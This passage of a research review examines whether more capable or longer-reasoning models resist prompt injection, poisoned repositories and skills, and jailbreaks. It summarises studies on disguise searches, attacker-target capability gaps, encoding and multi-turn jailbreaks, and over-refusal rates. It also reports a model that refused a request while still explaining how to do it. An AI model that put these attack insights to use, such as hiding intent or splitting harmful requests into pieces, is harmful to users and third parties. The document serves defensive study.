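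Models are better at detecting these attacks when that is their only task. Schmotz and colleagues asked models whether they would recommend a skill to a user. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max recommended 97.1% of the clean skills and 16.2% of the poisoned ones, while Opus 4.5 recommended only 4.4% of the poisoned ones. But when GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was using skills to do a job, with no policy to guide it, it carried out 64.7% of the context-dependent steps. The two tests aren't equivalent, because a reviewer can reject a skill on a vague suspicion, whereas an agent has to decide about a particular step. Still, the size of the gap suggests that these models often fail to use their ability to recognize attacks.

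More capable models are not always better at spotting planted instructions. Kao and colleagues asked models whether a README file was safe. GPT-4o and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 each flagged 90% of the files with planted instructions and none of the clean ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 80%, but the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged only 30%. When the harmful instruction was in a linked document, no model flagged more than 30%. The models had to answer yes or no before explaining, so a more careful prompt might have produced better results.

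### Disguises that fool the stronger agents

A repository can also look clean to an agent that is watching for attacks. In mid-2026, Mozilla's AI bug-bounty programme, 0DIN, demonstrated this on Claude Code. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026) describes how a clean-looking repository could expose an agent to prompt injection and give an attacker remote control of the machine and access to its login details. This one demonstration shows that such an attack is possible, but without a success rate or a comparison between models, it can't show whether a more capable agent would have been harder to fool.

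*Trojan Horse* (Yang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) makes that comparison across four agents: Claude Code with Opus 4.8, Codex with GPT-5.6 Luna, the OpenClaw harness with GLM-5.2, and DeepSeek's harness with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. An automated system searched for disguises by revising each poisoned repository until the target agent triggered the hidden code or the system ran out of attempts. The search succeeded for 64.7% of the repositories against Claude Code and for 73% to 75% against each of the others.

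Yang and colleagues then tested each of the 384 successful repositories on the agents it hadn't been built for. The table shows average success rates, calculated from their results.

| Effect of the hidden code | Built against Claude Code, run on the other three | Built against the other three, run on Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Steals data | 78.6% | 32.3% |
| Deletes files | 84.5% | 29.0% |
| Tampers with information | 64.0% | 25.9% |
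| Adds a backdoor | 37.3% | 29.2% |

Disguises that passed Claude Code's review usually worked on the other agents too, except for backdoors, while most disguises built for the other agents failed on Claude Code. The public competitions found the same asymmetry. Yang and colleagues suggest that a harder target filters out weaker disguises, and the differences between the rows support this. The search succeeded against Claude Code in only 41% of attempts to steal data, so the disguises that worked were probably unusually good. It succeeded in every attempt to add a backdoor, so Claude Code filtered out none of those disguises, and they transferred little better than the ones built for other agents. Backdoors may also transfer badly because they depend more on how each agent edits code.

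Opus 4.8 was therefore harder to fool than the other models, but it was fooled in much the same way. The results don't suggest that understanding more gave it a special weakness. Anthropic's safety training could explain why it was more resistant, so the results don't show that greater capability was the cause.

Comparing models from the same company helps answer that question. Yang and colleagues tested several versions of each company's models in the same harness. The next table gives average success rates for the repositories built against other companies' agents, so that no model is tested on disguises designed for it.

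| Models compared | Less capable version | More capable version |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash and Pro | 53.6% | 61.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol | 64.7% | 61.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 | 30.1% | 27.1% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash and GLM-5.3 | 41.9% | 28.4% |

The stronger model had a clearly lower rate in one pair, a higher rate in another, and a rate about three points lower in the other two. Each average covers fewer than 300 repositories, so a three-point gap could easily be chance. At most, the table shows a weak tendency for stronger models to resist better. The difference between companies is much larger. The disguises fooled Sol, the stronger OpenAI model, about twice as often as they fooled Sonnet 5, the weaker Claude model.

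## When the user is the attacker, do more capable models resist better?

More capable models usually refuse plainly harmful requests more often. But they don't reliably resist a user who disguises the request, and some disguises work only on models capable enough to understand them. Safety training and the attacker's skill seem to matter at least as much as the model's capability.

Suppose a user asks a coding agent for a program that secretly records everything a library's staff type, and says the staff have agreed to it. The agent has to decide whether to believe this.

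### Size with and without safety training

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, ran unusually controlled tests of model size. They turned models from two families, Pythia and Qwen2.5, into classifiers that made simple judgements, such as whether an email was spam or a film review was positive. The models ranged from 7.6 million to about 14 billion parameters. Three automated attacks added 10 to 25 tokens to each input to make the classifier change its answer. The researchers counted only inputs that the model had classified correctly before the attack, so a weak model's ordinary mistakes did not affect the results.

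Among models without safety training, larger ones resisted attacks better on some tasks but not on others. One attack fooled the smallest Pythia model on nearly every film review and the largest on fewer than 20%. On a spam task, the same attack worked better against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. Size made no difference on a task that compared the lengths of two words.

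One test, closer to a jailbreak, used attacks meant to get Qwen2.5 chat models to answer harmful questions. Each larger model resisted better than the next smaller one. Howe and colleagues think this trend was steadier than the one for classifiers because the chat models, unlike the classifiers, already had safety training.

Their next experiment supports that explanation. They put the classifiers through adversarial training, in which a developer attacks the model, adds the attacked inputs to its training data with the correct answers, and repeats. Five rounds reduced the attack success rate on several tasks from over 90% to under 20%. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach the same resistance, but they used more computing power in total because each round required more.

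After training against attack tokens at the end of the input, larger models also resisted tokens inserted slightly earlier, while small models' resistance to them improved more slowly or stopped improving. No model resisted tokens at the start of the input. Larger models seem to learn more from each example of an attack, but size gives little reliable resistance without such examples.

Attackers can invest more too. Howe and colleagues calculated how much computing power an attacker needs for a 2% success rate, depending on how much the developer spent on adversarial training. The relationship is roughly

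attack cost = *c* × (defence cost)^*s*,

where *c* depends on the model and *s* is the slope of the line when both costs are plotted on logarithmic scales. The slope was below 1 for every model size. If it were 0.5, for example, a developer who spent four times as much would force the attacker to spend only twice as much. An attacker whose budget grows as fast as the developer's therefore gains ground.

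The slopes alone don't determine whether attackers or defenders win in the long run, because the lines for larger models were also higher and further to the left. For the same resources used on defence, a larger model took more resources to attack. If that shift continued, attacking a sufficiently large model would eventually take more resources than defending it.

This forecast extends a trend seen in models of at most 12 billion parameters, and part of the extra computing power the attacker needs comes from running a larger model on each try. The forecast also applies poorly to someone who talks a coding agent into writing malware, since typing a plausible story takes almost no computing power.

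### The gap between attacker and target

Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, studied attacks that imitate human persuasion. An attacker language model wrote prompts to get a target model to comply with harmful requests. The study tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs, with 29 targets ranging from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to OpenAI's o3.

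Most safety-trained models refuse to play the attacker, so the researchers first removed the refusals of 22 open models by training them on about 1,500 harmful examples. Each attacker had up to 25 tries at a request. For each pair of attacker and target, the researchers kept the result of the most successful of four attack methods.

More capable attackers succeeded more often, and more capable targets gave in less often. Success started to fall quickly once the target was more capable than the attacker. Panfilov and colleagues measured capability by scores on MMLU-Pro and defined the capability gap as

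gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score), where logit(*p*) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

The logit stretches the ends of the scale, so a rise from 90% to 95% counts for more than a rise from 50% to 55%. For each target, they then fitted the line

logit(attack success rate) = *k* × gap + *b*.

Here *k* is how strongly success responds to the gap, and *b* sets the success rate when the two models are equally capable. A target with better safety training has a lower *b*. Converted back from logits to percentages, the line becomes an S-shaped curve. The median values were *k* = 1.73 and *b* = −0.79, which give these predictions:

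| Attacker's MMLU-Pro score | Target's MMLU-Pro score | Predicted attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 82% | 62% | 73% |
| Same as the target's | Any | 31% |
| 62% | 82% | 7% |

The middle row matters most when attackers can use the same models as everyone else. On the median curve, an attacker using a copy of the target that doesn't refuse requests would succeed on 31% of requests, regardless of how capable both models were. Greater capability therefore protects a model only while it is more capable than the models attackers can use.

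For the same reason, Panfilov and colleagues point out that releasing a much stronger open model increases the risk to systems already in use. Anyone can download such a model and train away its refusals. This is much harder when the developer keeps the weights private, so the advantage of the strongest private models depends partly on secrecy.

The curve is better evidence about attackers than about targets. For any one target, the gap between attacker and target changes only when the attacker changes, so a good fit shows only that stronger attackers do better. Evidence that capability protects the target has to come from comparing different targets, which also differ in age and safety training.

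Some early Llama models show how much training can matter. The three Llama 2 models and Llama 3 8B resisted far better than their scores predicted. Panfilov and colleagues left these four out of the median curve and suggest that Llama 2's safety training made it refuse too many requests, including some harmless ones, and that Llama 3 8B had adversarial training. Later Llama models followed the general trend.

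Among the other 25 targets, a curve based on capability alone accounted for 83% of the variation in how far the most successful attack got. The relationship was much weaker for planted text in the competitions. One likely reason is that Panfilov and colleagues compared very weak models with some of the strongest then available, whereas most models in the competitions were close to the frontier, where differences in training can easily outweigh differences in capability.

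Panfilov and colleagues also predict that human attackers will become less effective as models become more capable than they are. They did not test any people, and represented a human attacker with an assumed MMLU-Pro score of 89.8%. Unlike the four automated methods, people learn from experience and reuse tricks that worked on other requests.

General capability may also be the wrong measure of an attacker's skill. Success at attacking correlated most strongly with scores on MMLU-Pro's social science questions, and less with scores on its science and engineering questions. Panfilov and colleagues suspect that good attackers rely on psychological insight. If so, a model that improved only at programming might not become much better at talking other models into harmful actions.

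### Disguises that only capable models can follow

The capability-gap curve implies that a stronger target is always harder for a given attacker to persuade. Among small models, that holds for only some attacks. In *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested 59 models of up to 5 billion parameters against 12 kinds of attack. Size made almost no difference to the average attack success rate, with a rank correlation of 0.11 that could easily be chance.

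The average combines two opposite trends. Models with higher scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, tended to comply with direct harmful requests less often (a correlation of −0.71). But they tended to comply more often when attacked with Crescendo, a conversation that starts harmlessly and gradually turns harmful (0.54), or SimpleAdaptive, a long, elaborate prompt with an automatically optimised ending (0.55). Attack success also tended to rise with model size for SimpleAdaptive (0.50) and for AutoDAN, which evolves new prompts from jailbreaks that people have written (0.44).

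Results for the Qwen3 family, including a larger model that the researchers tested for comparison, show both trends:

| Attack | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 35.7% | 24.3% | 22.9% | 20.0% |
| Crescendo | 30.0% | 38.6% | 38.6% | 45.7% |
| SimpleAdaptive | 41.4% | 60.0% | 70.0% | 95.7% |
| AutoDAN | 48.6% | 70.0% | 48.6% | 10.0% |

The largest model was the best at refusing a direct request but by far the easiest to fool with SimpleAdaptive. AutoDAN's success rose with model size and then fell, perhaps because the larger models had learned to recognise the style of its prompts. The test had only 70 harmful questions, so differences of a few points mean little, but the differences in the SimpleAdaptive and AutoDAN results are much larger.

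Wang, He and colleagues attribute the rising rates to better comprehension. To check part of this explanation, they had a separate model rate how relevant each answer was to the harmful request. The families that seemed to resist complicated attacks best gave the least relevant answers, so they had probably lost track of the request. Three attacks that use long prompts also had success rates 11 to 16 points higher against a version of Phi-3 that could read much longer inputs than against the standard version.

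The three-factor model predicts this pattern when reading improves faster than judgement. The pattern also suggests that the capability-gap curve no longer applies below a certain level, where a weaker target is harder to jailbreak because it can't follow the attack.

Training can matter far more than size in this range as well. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning had an average attack success rate of 28.9%. Two models of the same size, also trained on output from DeepSeek's models but with examples of reasoning about safety, had rates of 6.7% and 1.6%.

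Much larger models can also be open to new attacks because they understand more. In *Jailbreaking Large Language Models in Infinitely Many Ways*, Goldstein, La Malfa and colleagues (2025) sent encoded questions to three Llama 3.1 models and asked for encoded answers. They first asked for the capital of France. The 8-billion-parameter model repeated a meaningless phrase, while the 70-billion and 405-billion models answered correctly.

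They then tried 50 safe and 50 harmful requests, both in plain English and encoded, and report that the larger models were less safe against the encoded ones. An 8-billion-parameter model that can't decode a request can't give a harmful answer to it. The larger models could decode the requests, but their safety training had mostly used ordinary language, so they did not reliably recognise the harmful ones.

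Goldstein and colleagues found a similar divide between two Claude models. Claude 3.5 Haiku could not handle encoded questions, while the more capable Claude 3.5 Sonnet could. The comparison covers few models, but it is a clear example of an attack that depends on the target's capability. The weakness may be temporary, because one defence they propose has the model decode every message before answering, so that its safety training can apply to ordinary text.

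In a smaller study, *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, Niloy and Rahaman (2026) gave 250 harmful prompts to each of seven models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Larger models complied less often, with a rank correlation of −0.64 (p = 0.12). That would be a strong effect if it were real, but seven models are too few to tell. The 95% interval runs from roughly −0.94 to 0.22, so the data fit both a very strong protective effect and a slightly harmful one. They therefore don't establish Niloy and Rahaman's conclusion that size does not predict robustness.

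The result also depends on what counts as a successful attack. Niloy and Rahaman counted partly harmful answers as successes, and these made up most of the total. If only fully harmful answers count, the correlation calculated from their results changes from negative to positive, at about 0.32. A simpler scoring rule made Llama 3.1 8B look more than twice as vulnerable as Llama 3 8B, largely because the rule missed refusals that contained curly apostrophes.

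### Harmful requests to coding agents

In all these studies, the model only had to write an answer. A coding agent can also write the harmful program, run it and fix whatever goes wrong. AgentHarm (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) tested agents on 110 malicious tasks that required tools and several steps. Leading models of the time carried out many of them without a jailbreak. With a simple general-purpose jailbreak, the agents complied more often and were still skilled enough to complete the tasks.

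RedCode (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which concentrated on code, found that agents refused risky operations less often when the request described them in ordinary language than when it contained the code itself. Similarly, in the later CARI results, milder wording got past agents that had reacted to explicit commands. RedCode also included 160 requests to write harmful software, and stronger models such as GPT-4 tended to produce more sophisticated and effective programs.

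The most direct evidence on current agents comes from Anthropic. Its system card for Claude Sonnet 5 (June 2026) includes a test of harmful requests in Claude Code. The test has 61 malicious requests, such as writing malware or software for secretly monitoring someone, and 61 sensitive but permitted ones, such as testing a website for weaknesses. Anthropic ran each request ten times without the additional safeguards that may protect its products. It updated the test for its September system card, which covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, so the table shows the two sets of results separately.

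| Model | Malicious, refused (June) | Permitted, helped (June) | Malicious, refused (Sept.) | Permitted, helped (Sept.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76.6% | 97.3% | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 92.4% | 91.6% | 90.7% | 96.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 95.2% | 94.8% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | – | – | 83.6% | 99.7% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 96.2% | 89.2% | – | – |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 90.3% | 99.6% | 90.7% | 99.0% |
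| Claude Mythos 5.1 | – | – | 90.3% | 98.4% |

Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests 16 percentage points more often than Sonnet 4.6, but it also failed to help with 8.4% of permitted requests, up from 2.7%. It seems to have become both stricter and better at telling the two kinds of request apart. If it had only become stricter, both rates would have risen by similar amounts.

The size of the over-refusal problem is uncertain. On the updated test, Sonnet 5 failed to help with only 3.1% of permitted requests, and the September results don't include Sonnet 4.6.

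Mythos 5 helped with nearly all permitted requests and still refused about 90% of malicious ones, which would fit the idea that more capable models recognize intent better. But Opus 5, which is more capable than Sonnet 5, refused fewer malicious requests, and Mythos 5.1 did no better than Mythos 5. The test also has only 61 malicious requests. Running each one ten times doesn't add variety, and a five-point difference could come from just three of them. The 16-point improvement from Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5 is more convincing.

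That improvement was specific to coding. Anthropic also gave the models 112 harmful tasks to carry out on a computer, through the screen or the command line. Sonnet 5 refused 84.7% of them and Sonnet 4.6 refused 84.8%. Of the models in the September card, Opus 5 had the highest refusal rate on these tasks (93.8%) but the lowest in Claude Code. If a general ability to recognise harmful intent drove the results, the two tests should rank the models more similarly. Training that covered some situations better than others seems a more likely explanation.

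Anthropic had seen this kind of gap before. According to The Decoder, it found that Claude Opus 4.6, when operating a graphical interface, sometimes helped with misuse that it rarely or never helped with in text conversations. Opus 4.5 gave similar results. Anthropic concluded that its standard training probably worked less well in graphical settings.

OpenAI published GPT-5.3-Codex's refusal rates for harmful requests in conversation but warned that they don't reflect the real-world risk from a model built for coding. A model that reliably refuses to explain how to do something harmful may therefore refuse less reliably when it has tools and a task to finish.

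OpenAI has also trained its coding models specifically to handle harmful tasks, and its *Addendum to GPT‑5.2 System Card* (2025) lists this training among the safeguards for GPT-5.2-Codex. In 2026, OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, including during longer tasks. Astra is the more capable model, but OpenAI had also introduced new safety training methods and says it trained Astra to refuse harmful cyber requests more reliably. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of capability from that of training.

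### Requests that depend on who is asking

Whether some users' requests are harmful depends on facts outside the prompt, as with the instruction about the backup server. The library's owner may ask an agent to look for weaknesses in the library's website, and a thief may send the same message. A more capable agent can notice inconsistencies in the user's story or look for evidence of ownership in the project's files. If the story is consistent and there is no such evidence, even a more capable agent can't tell whether the user is lying.

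More capable Claude models aren't always more sceptical of such stories. In Anthropic's automated behavioural tests, Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more willing than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation it couldn't verify, although it was much better at most of the cybersecurity tasks in the same system card. In tests on election-related requests, Sonnet 5 was sometimes more receptive than Sonnet 4.6 to a sympathetic explanation, such as a claim that the user was doing authorised security testing. Anthropic judged that the resulting answers gave little real help to an attacker.

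Sonnet 5 also tends to raise concerns earlier than previous models, for instance by asking what a program is for before writing it. This can expose a careless attacker and helps an honest user whose request was unclear, but a prepared attacker will have an answer ready.

A model can refuse a request and still help with it. In another election test, a user kept rephrasing a request for a list of invented supporters. Mythos 5.1 kept declining to write the list, but in doing so it described how to make one. A test that records only whether the model refused could count that as a complete success.

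Developers have responded partly by restricting who can use certain capabilities. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), the general version of Astra finds and fixes security problems in code, but refuses to write working demonstrations of how to exploit them. OpenAI gives fuller access to a small group of testers and plans to extend it through a programme for defenders. It has also trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk.

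Anthropic has a similar arrangement, described in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable is available to everyone and has stronger safeguards, while organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos.

These restrictions don't depend on the model guessing whether a user is honest, but they also block legitimate work. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Vals AI got refusals on nearly 100% of the biology and cybersecurity questions it gave Claude Fable 5. Mythos 5, the same model with looser safeguards, helped with about 99% of permitted requests in Anthropic's coding test. The two tests used different questions, but the contrast suggests that the safeguards around the model, rather than its own judgement, caused most of the refusals.

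Refusals also hinder defenders. A programmer often needs to demonstrate that a weakness is real to persuade colleagues to fix it, and the general version of Astra won't write that demonstration. An attacker who meets the same refusal can look for a less restricted model. Over-refusal can therefore leave people less secure even when it lowers a model's attack success rate.

### The damage from an agent that complies

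To measure part of the damage a stronger agent could do, Anthropic tests "helpful-only" versions of its models, which have less of the training that makes them refuse. It asks them to run a campaign on simulated social media to discourage people from voting for a candidate. In June, the helpful-only Sonnet 4.6 met 41.8% of the criteria for a successful campaign, compared with 50.8% for Sonnet 5 and 73.3% for Opus 4.8. On a revised test in September, the median score was 18.5 out of 32 for Sonnet 5 and 29.5 for Mythos 5.1.

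The ordinary versions of the models in the June test refused these tasks almost immediately. The scores show what an attacker might gain by getting past the refusals, if the jailbreak leaves the model's skills intact, as it largely did in AgentHarm. They don't measure harm to real people, because the social media users were simulated too.

The Claude Code results allow a rough comparison of the two effects. Sonnet 4.6 failed to refuse 23.4% of malicious requests, and Sonnet 5 failed to refuse 7.6%. If attackers sent each model the same requests once, Sonnet 5 would have to do about three times as much damage each time it complied to cause the same total harm. The influence-campaign scores don't suggest an increase that large between these two models.

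But a fixed list of 61 requests doesn't capture how attackers adapt. They can drop the requests that fail, keep the ones that work, and ask for a harmful program in pieces that each look harmless. They can also give a more capable agent a larger project. An attacker who finds one cover story that works reliably may get months of skilled work from it, and the average refusal rate will hardly affect him.

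The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* describes a real project on that scale. A single subscriber, whom Anthropic believes to be a consultant working with Mali's intelligence service, used Claude to do the engineering for a surveillance platform. It monitored about 25 million SIM cards across the country's three mobile networks and bypassed a legal requirement for a court order. Much of the programming for such a platform probably resembles ordinary work on databases and telephone records, so its purpose would be hard to recognise from any one request. The finished platform ran on other, locally installed models, so it kept working after Anthropic banned the account.

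## Does reasoning for longer help an agent recognise an attack?

Longer reasoning usually helps a model apply a clear rule about which text to ignore. It does little to help a model judge an ambiguous request. In tests of agents, it has made some models harder to hijack and others easier.

Letting a model write more reasoning before it answers or acts can improve its work without retraining. Researchers call the computing power used when the model runs inference-time compute. If the library volunteer's agent comes across the comment about the calendar script, more reasoning may lead it to consider what the script does and whether she would want it to run. The agent may also work out how to run a script that it would otherwise have got wrong, which helps the attacker if the script is malicious.

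### Clear rules and ambiguous requests

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) varied how long two early OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, reasoned while under attack. They did not train the models against these attacks or tell them what kind to expect.

Most of the tasks had a clear right answer. In one group, the model had to solve a maths problem and ignore everything between two tags, where the attacker could write almost anything. The attacker tried to make the model answer 42, add 1 to the correct answer or multiply it by 7. Some attacks filled the space between the tags with many examples of the wrong behaviour. In others, a second language model wrote the attack and had up to 25 tries, learning from each failure. Stronger attacks succeeded more often, but the success rate of an attack of a given strength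 generally fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer.

In the test most like an agent's work, the model had to answer a question from a web page in which the researchers had planted instructions to output a particular word. When the model reasoned for long enough, the attack's success rate fell to zero in most settings.

The attack success rate sometimes rose before it fell. When the attacker wanted the answer multiplied by 7, the attack failed against models that reasoned very little and worked better against models that reasoned somewhat more. Zaremba and colleagues think the models that reasoned least lacked the computation to follow the attacker's pattern. Weak agents likewise appear safer partly because they are unable to do what the attacker wants.

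The main exception was harmful requests. The researchers gave an attacker model a request for something like a phishing email and let it try any wording that might elicit relevant information. It succeeded within a few attempts however long the target reasoned, often by removing the signs of bad intent and asking for general information. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this more to the scoring than to the target. The grader compared each answer with the original harmful request, while the target received only the harmless-looking version, which its policies may have allowed it to answer. But a dishonest user can hide their intent in the same way, and a model can't discover that intent by reasoning for longer if the prompt leaves it out.

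Human attackers also needed more attempts when the model reasoned for longer. Forty people attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning without knowing which level they faced. They averaged 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest, with little difference between the three middle levels.

More reasoning did not always help. At all but the lowest reasoning level, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases where the model reasoned longest than in typical cases. Zaremba and colleagues suspect that the model got stuck in unproductive loops, and they warn that attackers could cause this deliberately. Attackers can also try to make a model reason less, which worked well against o1-mini and less well against o1-preview.

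The results cover only part of what a coding agent has to do. Zaremba and colleagues say that to respond safely, a model must be able to separate the parts of its input, have and know a specification of what is allowed, and apply that specification to the case in front of it. They claim progress only on applying the specification. Coding agents may not be able to separate their input reliably, because Ye and colleagues found that models often treat planted text as the user's if it sounds like the user. Specifying what is allowed is also difficult, because a coding agent needs to follow some of the instructions in a project and so rarely gets a rule as simple as ignoring everything between two tags.

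### Open models and visible reasoning

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, ran similar tests on 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They set the length of the reasoning directly, at limits from 100 to 16,000 tokens. If a model reached its limit, they cut it off and asked for a final answer. If it tried to stop early, they added the word "Wait" so that it continued.

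In the prompt injection test, a passage of data contained an unrelated instruction, and the prompt told the model not to follow instructions in the data. QwQ-32B ignored the planted instruction about 35% of the time with 100 tokens of reasoning and about 75% with 16,000. Wu and colleagues attribute the gain mainly to the warning in the prompt, which longer reasoning gave the models more opportunity to recall and apply. Some of the gain may also come from the test's design, since a model that has to stop after 100 tokens may answer before it has finished reasoning.

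Extra reasoning made little difference to how often models refused harmful requests. Qwen3-8B, for example, refused about 70% of them at every reasoning length. Wu and colleagues suggest that ambiguity may be the reason, as Zaremba and colleagues did earlier.

They then scored the reasoning instead of the final answer, counting an attack as successful if malicious content appeared anywhere in the reasoning. This reversed the trend. The resistance of R1-Qwen-14B to prompt injection fell from about 90% with 100 tokens of reasoning to below 20% with 16,000. If every token has some chance of being malicious, longer reasoning is more likely to contain at least one that is, just as an attacker with more tries is more likely to succeed at least once.

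This inverse scaling comes partly from the measure itself, because a longer text contains everything in its shorter beginning. The measure may also penalise a model for considering an attack and rejecting it. In an example from Zaremba and colleagues, the model considered the planted claim that the answer was 42, noted that the claim was inside the block it had to ignore, and solved the multiplication.

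Whether malicious content in a model's reasoning does any harm depends on who can see it. Wu and colleagues point out that earlier work, including that of Zaremba and colleagues, assumed that attackers could not see the reasoning. Visible reasoning is a serious problem if the attacker wants information, such as a secret key in the prompt or instructions for a crime, because the reasoning can reveal it even when the final answer doesn't. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that it matters less for prompt injection, since that attacker usually wants to change the model's final action.

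Hiding the reasoning gives no protection if the model can use tools while it reasons. Wu and colleagues simulated this by telling open models that they could call outside services while reasoning. Phi-4-reasoning avoided unsafe calls in 100% of cases when its reasoning was limited to 100 tokens, but in only about 87% when the limit was 8,000. The models had no built-in ability to make such calls, so the test is only a rough guide to real agents. But coding agents alternate between reasoning and running commands, so they can do harm before they finish reasoning.

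### Does reasoning help most where a model is already robust?

*Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) hypothesises that extra computation helps more when the parts of an attacked input resemble what the model saw in training, which would explain why it helps in some cases and not in others. If so, models that already have some resistance to an attack should gain the most, while models so disrupted by the attack that they can no longer follow their safety instructions should gain little.

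Researchers tested models that read images by changing an image's pixels to make the model produce a chosen sentence. They measured the model's loss on that sentence, where a higher loss meant more resistance to the attack. They then added an instruction to disregard any text in the image. For a model with extensive training on attacked images, the instruction raised the loss from 12.4 to 21.1. It made almost no difference to a model with moderate training (7.0 and 7.2), and the attack succeeded completely on a model with no such training. In a separate test, a reasoning model gained little from reasoning for longer until the researchers had made the part that processes images more robust.

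The hypothesis may not carry over to coding agents. Altered pixels can stop a model from seeing an image correctly, but an agent can easily read text planted in a README file. What it finds difficult is judging where the text came from.

### Agents with reasoning switched on and off

The evidence from agents is mixed. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,449 attacks from their competition, 30% succeeded against the reasoning version of Kimi K2 and 35% against the non-reasoning version. The real benefit may be larger, because the replayed set included attacks that competitors had originally found against the reasoning version, but the two versions may also differ in training. Most of the other models in the competition had reasoning turned off, and Dziemian and colleagues describe their analysis of the question as brief. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports that in the earlier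 competition, reasoning made Claude 3.7 Sonnet only marginally more robust, and longer reasoning made almost no difference to o3-mini.

Anthropic tested the same models with and without extended reasoning for its February 2026 system card on Claude Opus 4.6. The table shows how often a single attack attempt succeeded without additional safeguards. The attacks differed between settings, so only figures in the same column can be compared.

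| Model | Reasoning | Coding | Computer use | Browser use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Off | 31.6% | 19.0% | 16.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | On | 18.3% | 41.8% | 20.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Off | 0.7% | 35.4% | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | On | 0.3% | 28.0% | 6.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Off | 0.0% | 20.0% | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | On | 0.0% | 17.8% | 0.3% |

In coding, reasoning helped both models that had room to improve. The browser results fit McDonald and colleagues' hypothesis, since reasoning helped only Opus 4.6, the most robust of the three models. The computer-use results don't fit it, because attacks succeeded about equally often against Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 without reasoning, but reasoning more than doubled the attacks' success rate against Sonnet 4.5 and slightly lowered it against Opus 4.6.

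Opus 4.6 also did worse with reasoning on attacks drawn from the first public competition. An attacker with 100 attempts had a 21.7% chance of success with reasoning on and 14.8% with it off. Reasoning had helped earlier Claude models on this test. Anthropic was still investigating the cause, but its investigation was limited because it had no access to the test's scenarios or the models' responses.

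In *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) made a more controlled comparison using AgentDojo. They replayed each task up to the moment the agent read the planted text, then let the agent continue from there several times, with reasoning on and off.

| Model | Hijacked, reasoning off | Hijacked, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42% | 32% |
| Qwen3-14B | 94% | 69% |
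| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B | 6% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62% | 80% |

The models faced different selections of tasks, so results in the table are best compared within each row. Reasoning helped both Qwen3 models and hurt the other two. *MCPTox* had found that reasoning hurt Qwen3 at every size, but it used poisoned tool descriptions, so the effect can vary even within one model family. In *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* (2026), reasoning also made Qwen-Flash easier to hijack in nearly every setting, and the success rate of one attack on banking tasks doubled from 33% to 66%. The paper attributes this to reasoning making the model better at carrying out complex planted goals but not at detecting them. This is plausible and might also explain Nemotron's very low attack success rate without reasoning, but neither experiment measured the ability to carry out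 planted goals separately from the ability to detect them.

Jia and colleagues also measured when the agent's decision takes shape. If *p* is the chance of a hijack from a given starting point and *q* is the average of *p* over all starting points, then the share of the variation in outcomes that the starting point accounts for is

V = variance of *p* / (*q*(1 − *q*)).

When V is 1, each starting point always leads to the same outcome. For Qwen3-8B without reasoning, V was 0.91, so the outcome was nearly settled once the agent had read the planted text. With reasoning, V was 0.62, so over a third of the variation depended on what happened after that point. In the banking tasks, the first 30% of the reasoning settled about a third of that remaining variation, and the first 70% settled about three-fifths of it.

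So the reasoning affects the decision and doesn't just justify one the model has already made. It also makes individual results less predictable. Two runs of the same case agreed 90–99% of the time without reasoning for most of the models, but 65–94% with it.

### Do agents that resist recognise the attack?

An agent that ignores planted instructions may have recognised an attack, or it may have just stuck to its task. *CodeIPI* (2026), a test in the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect Evals collection, records whether a coding agent resists the attack and whether it explicitly flags it. The test has 35 bug-fixing tasks with planted instructions and 10 without. The system prompt warned the agent about such instructions.

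| Model | Resisted, of 35 | Flagged, of 35 | All tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24 (68.6%) | 0 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 31 (88.6%) | 1 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 30 (85.7%) | 0 | 73.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34 (97.1%) | 0 | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30 (85.7%) | 0 | 44.4% |

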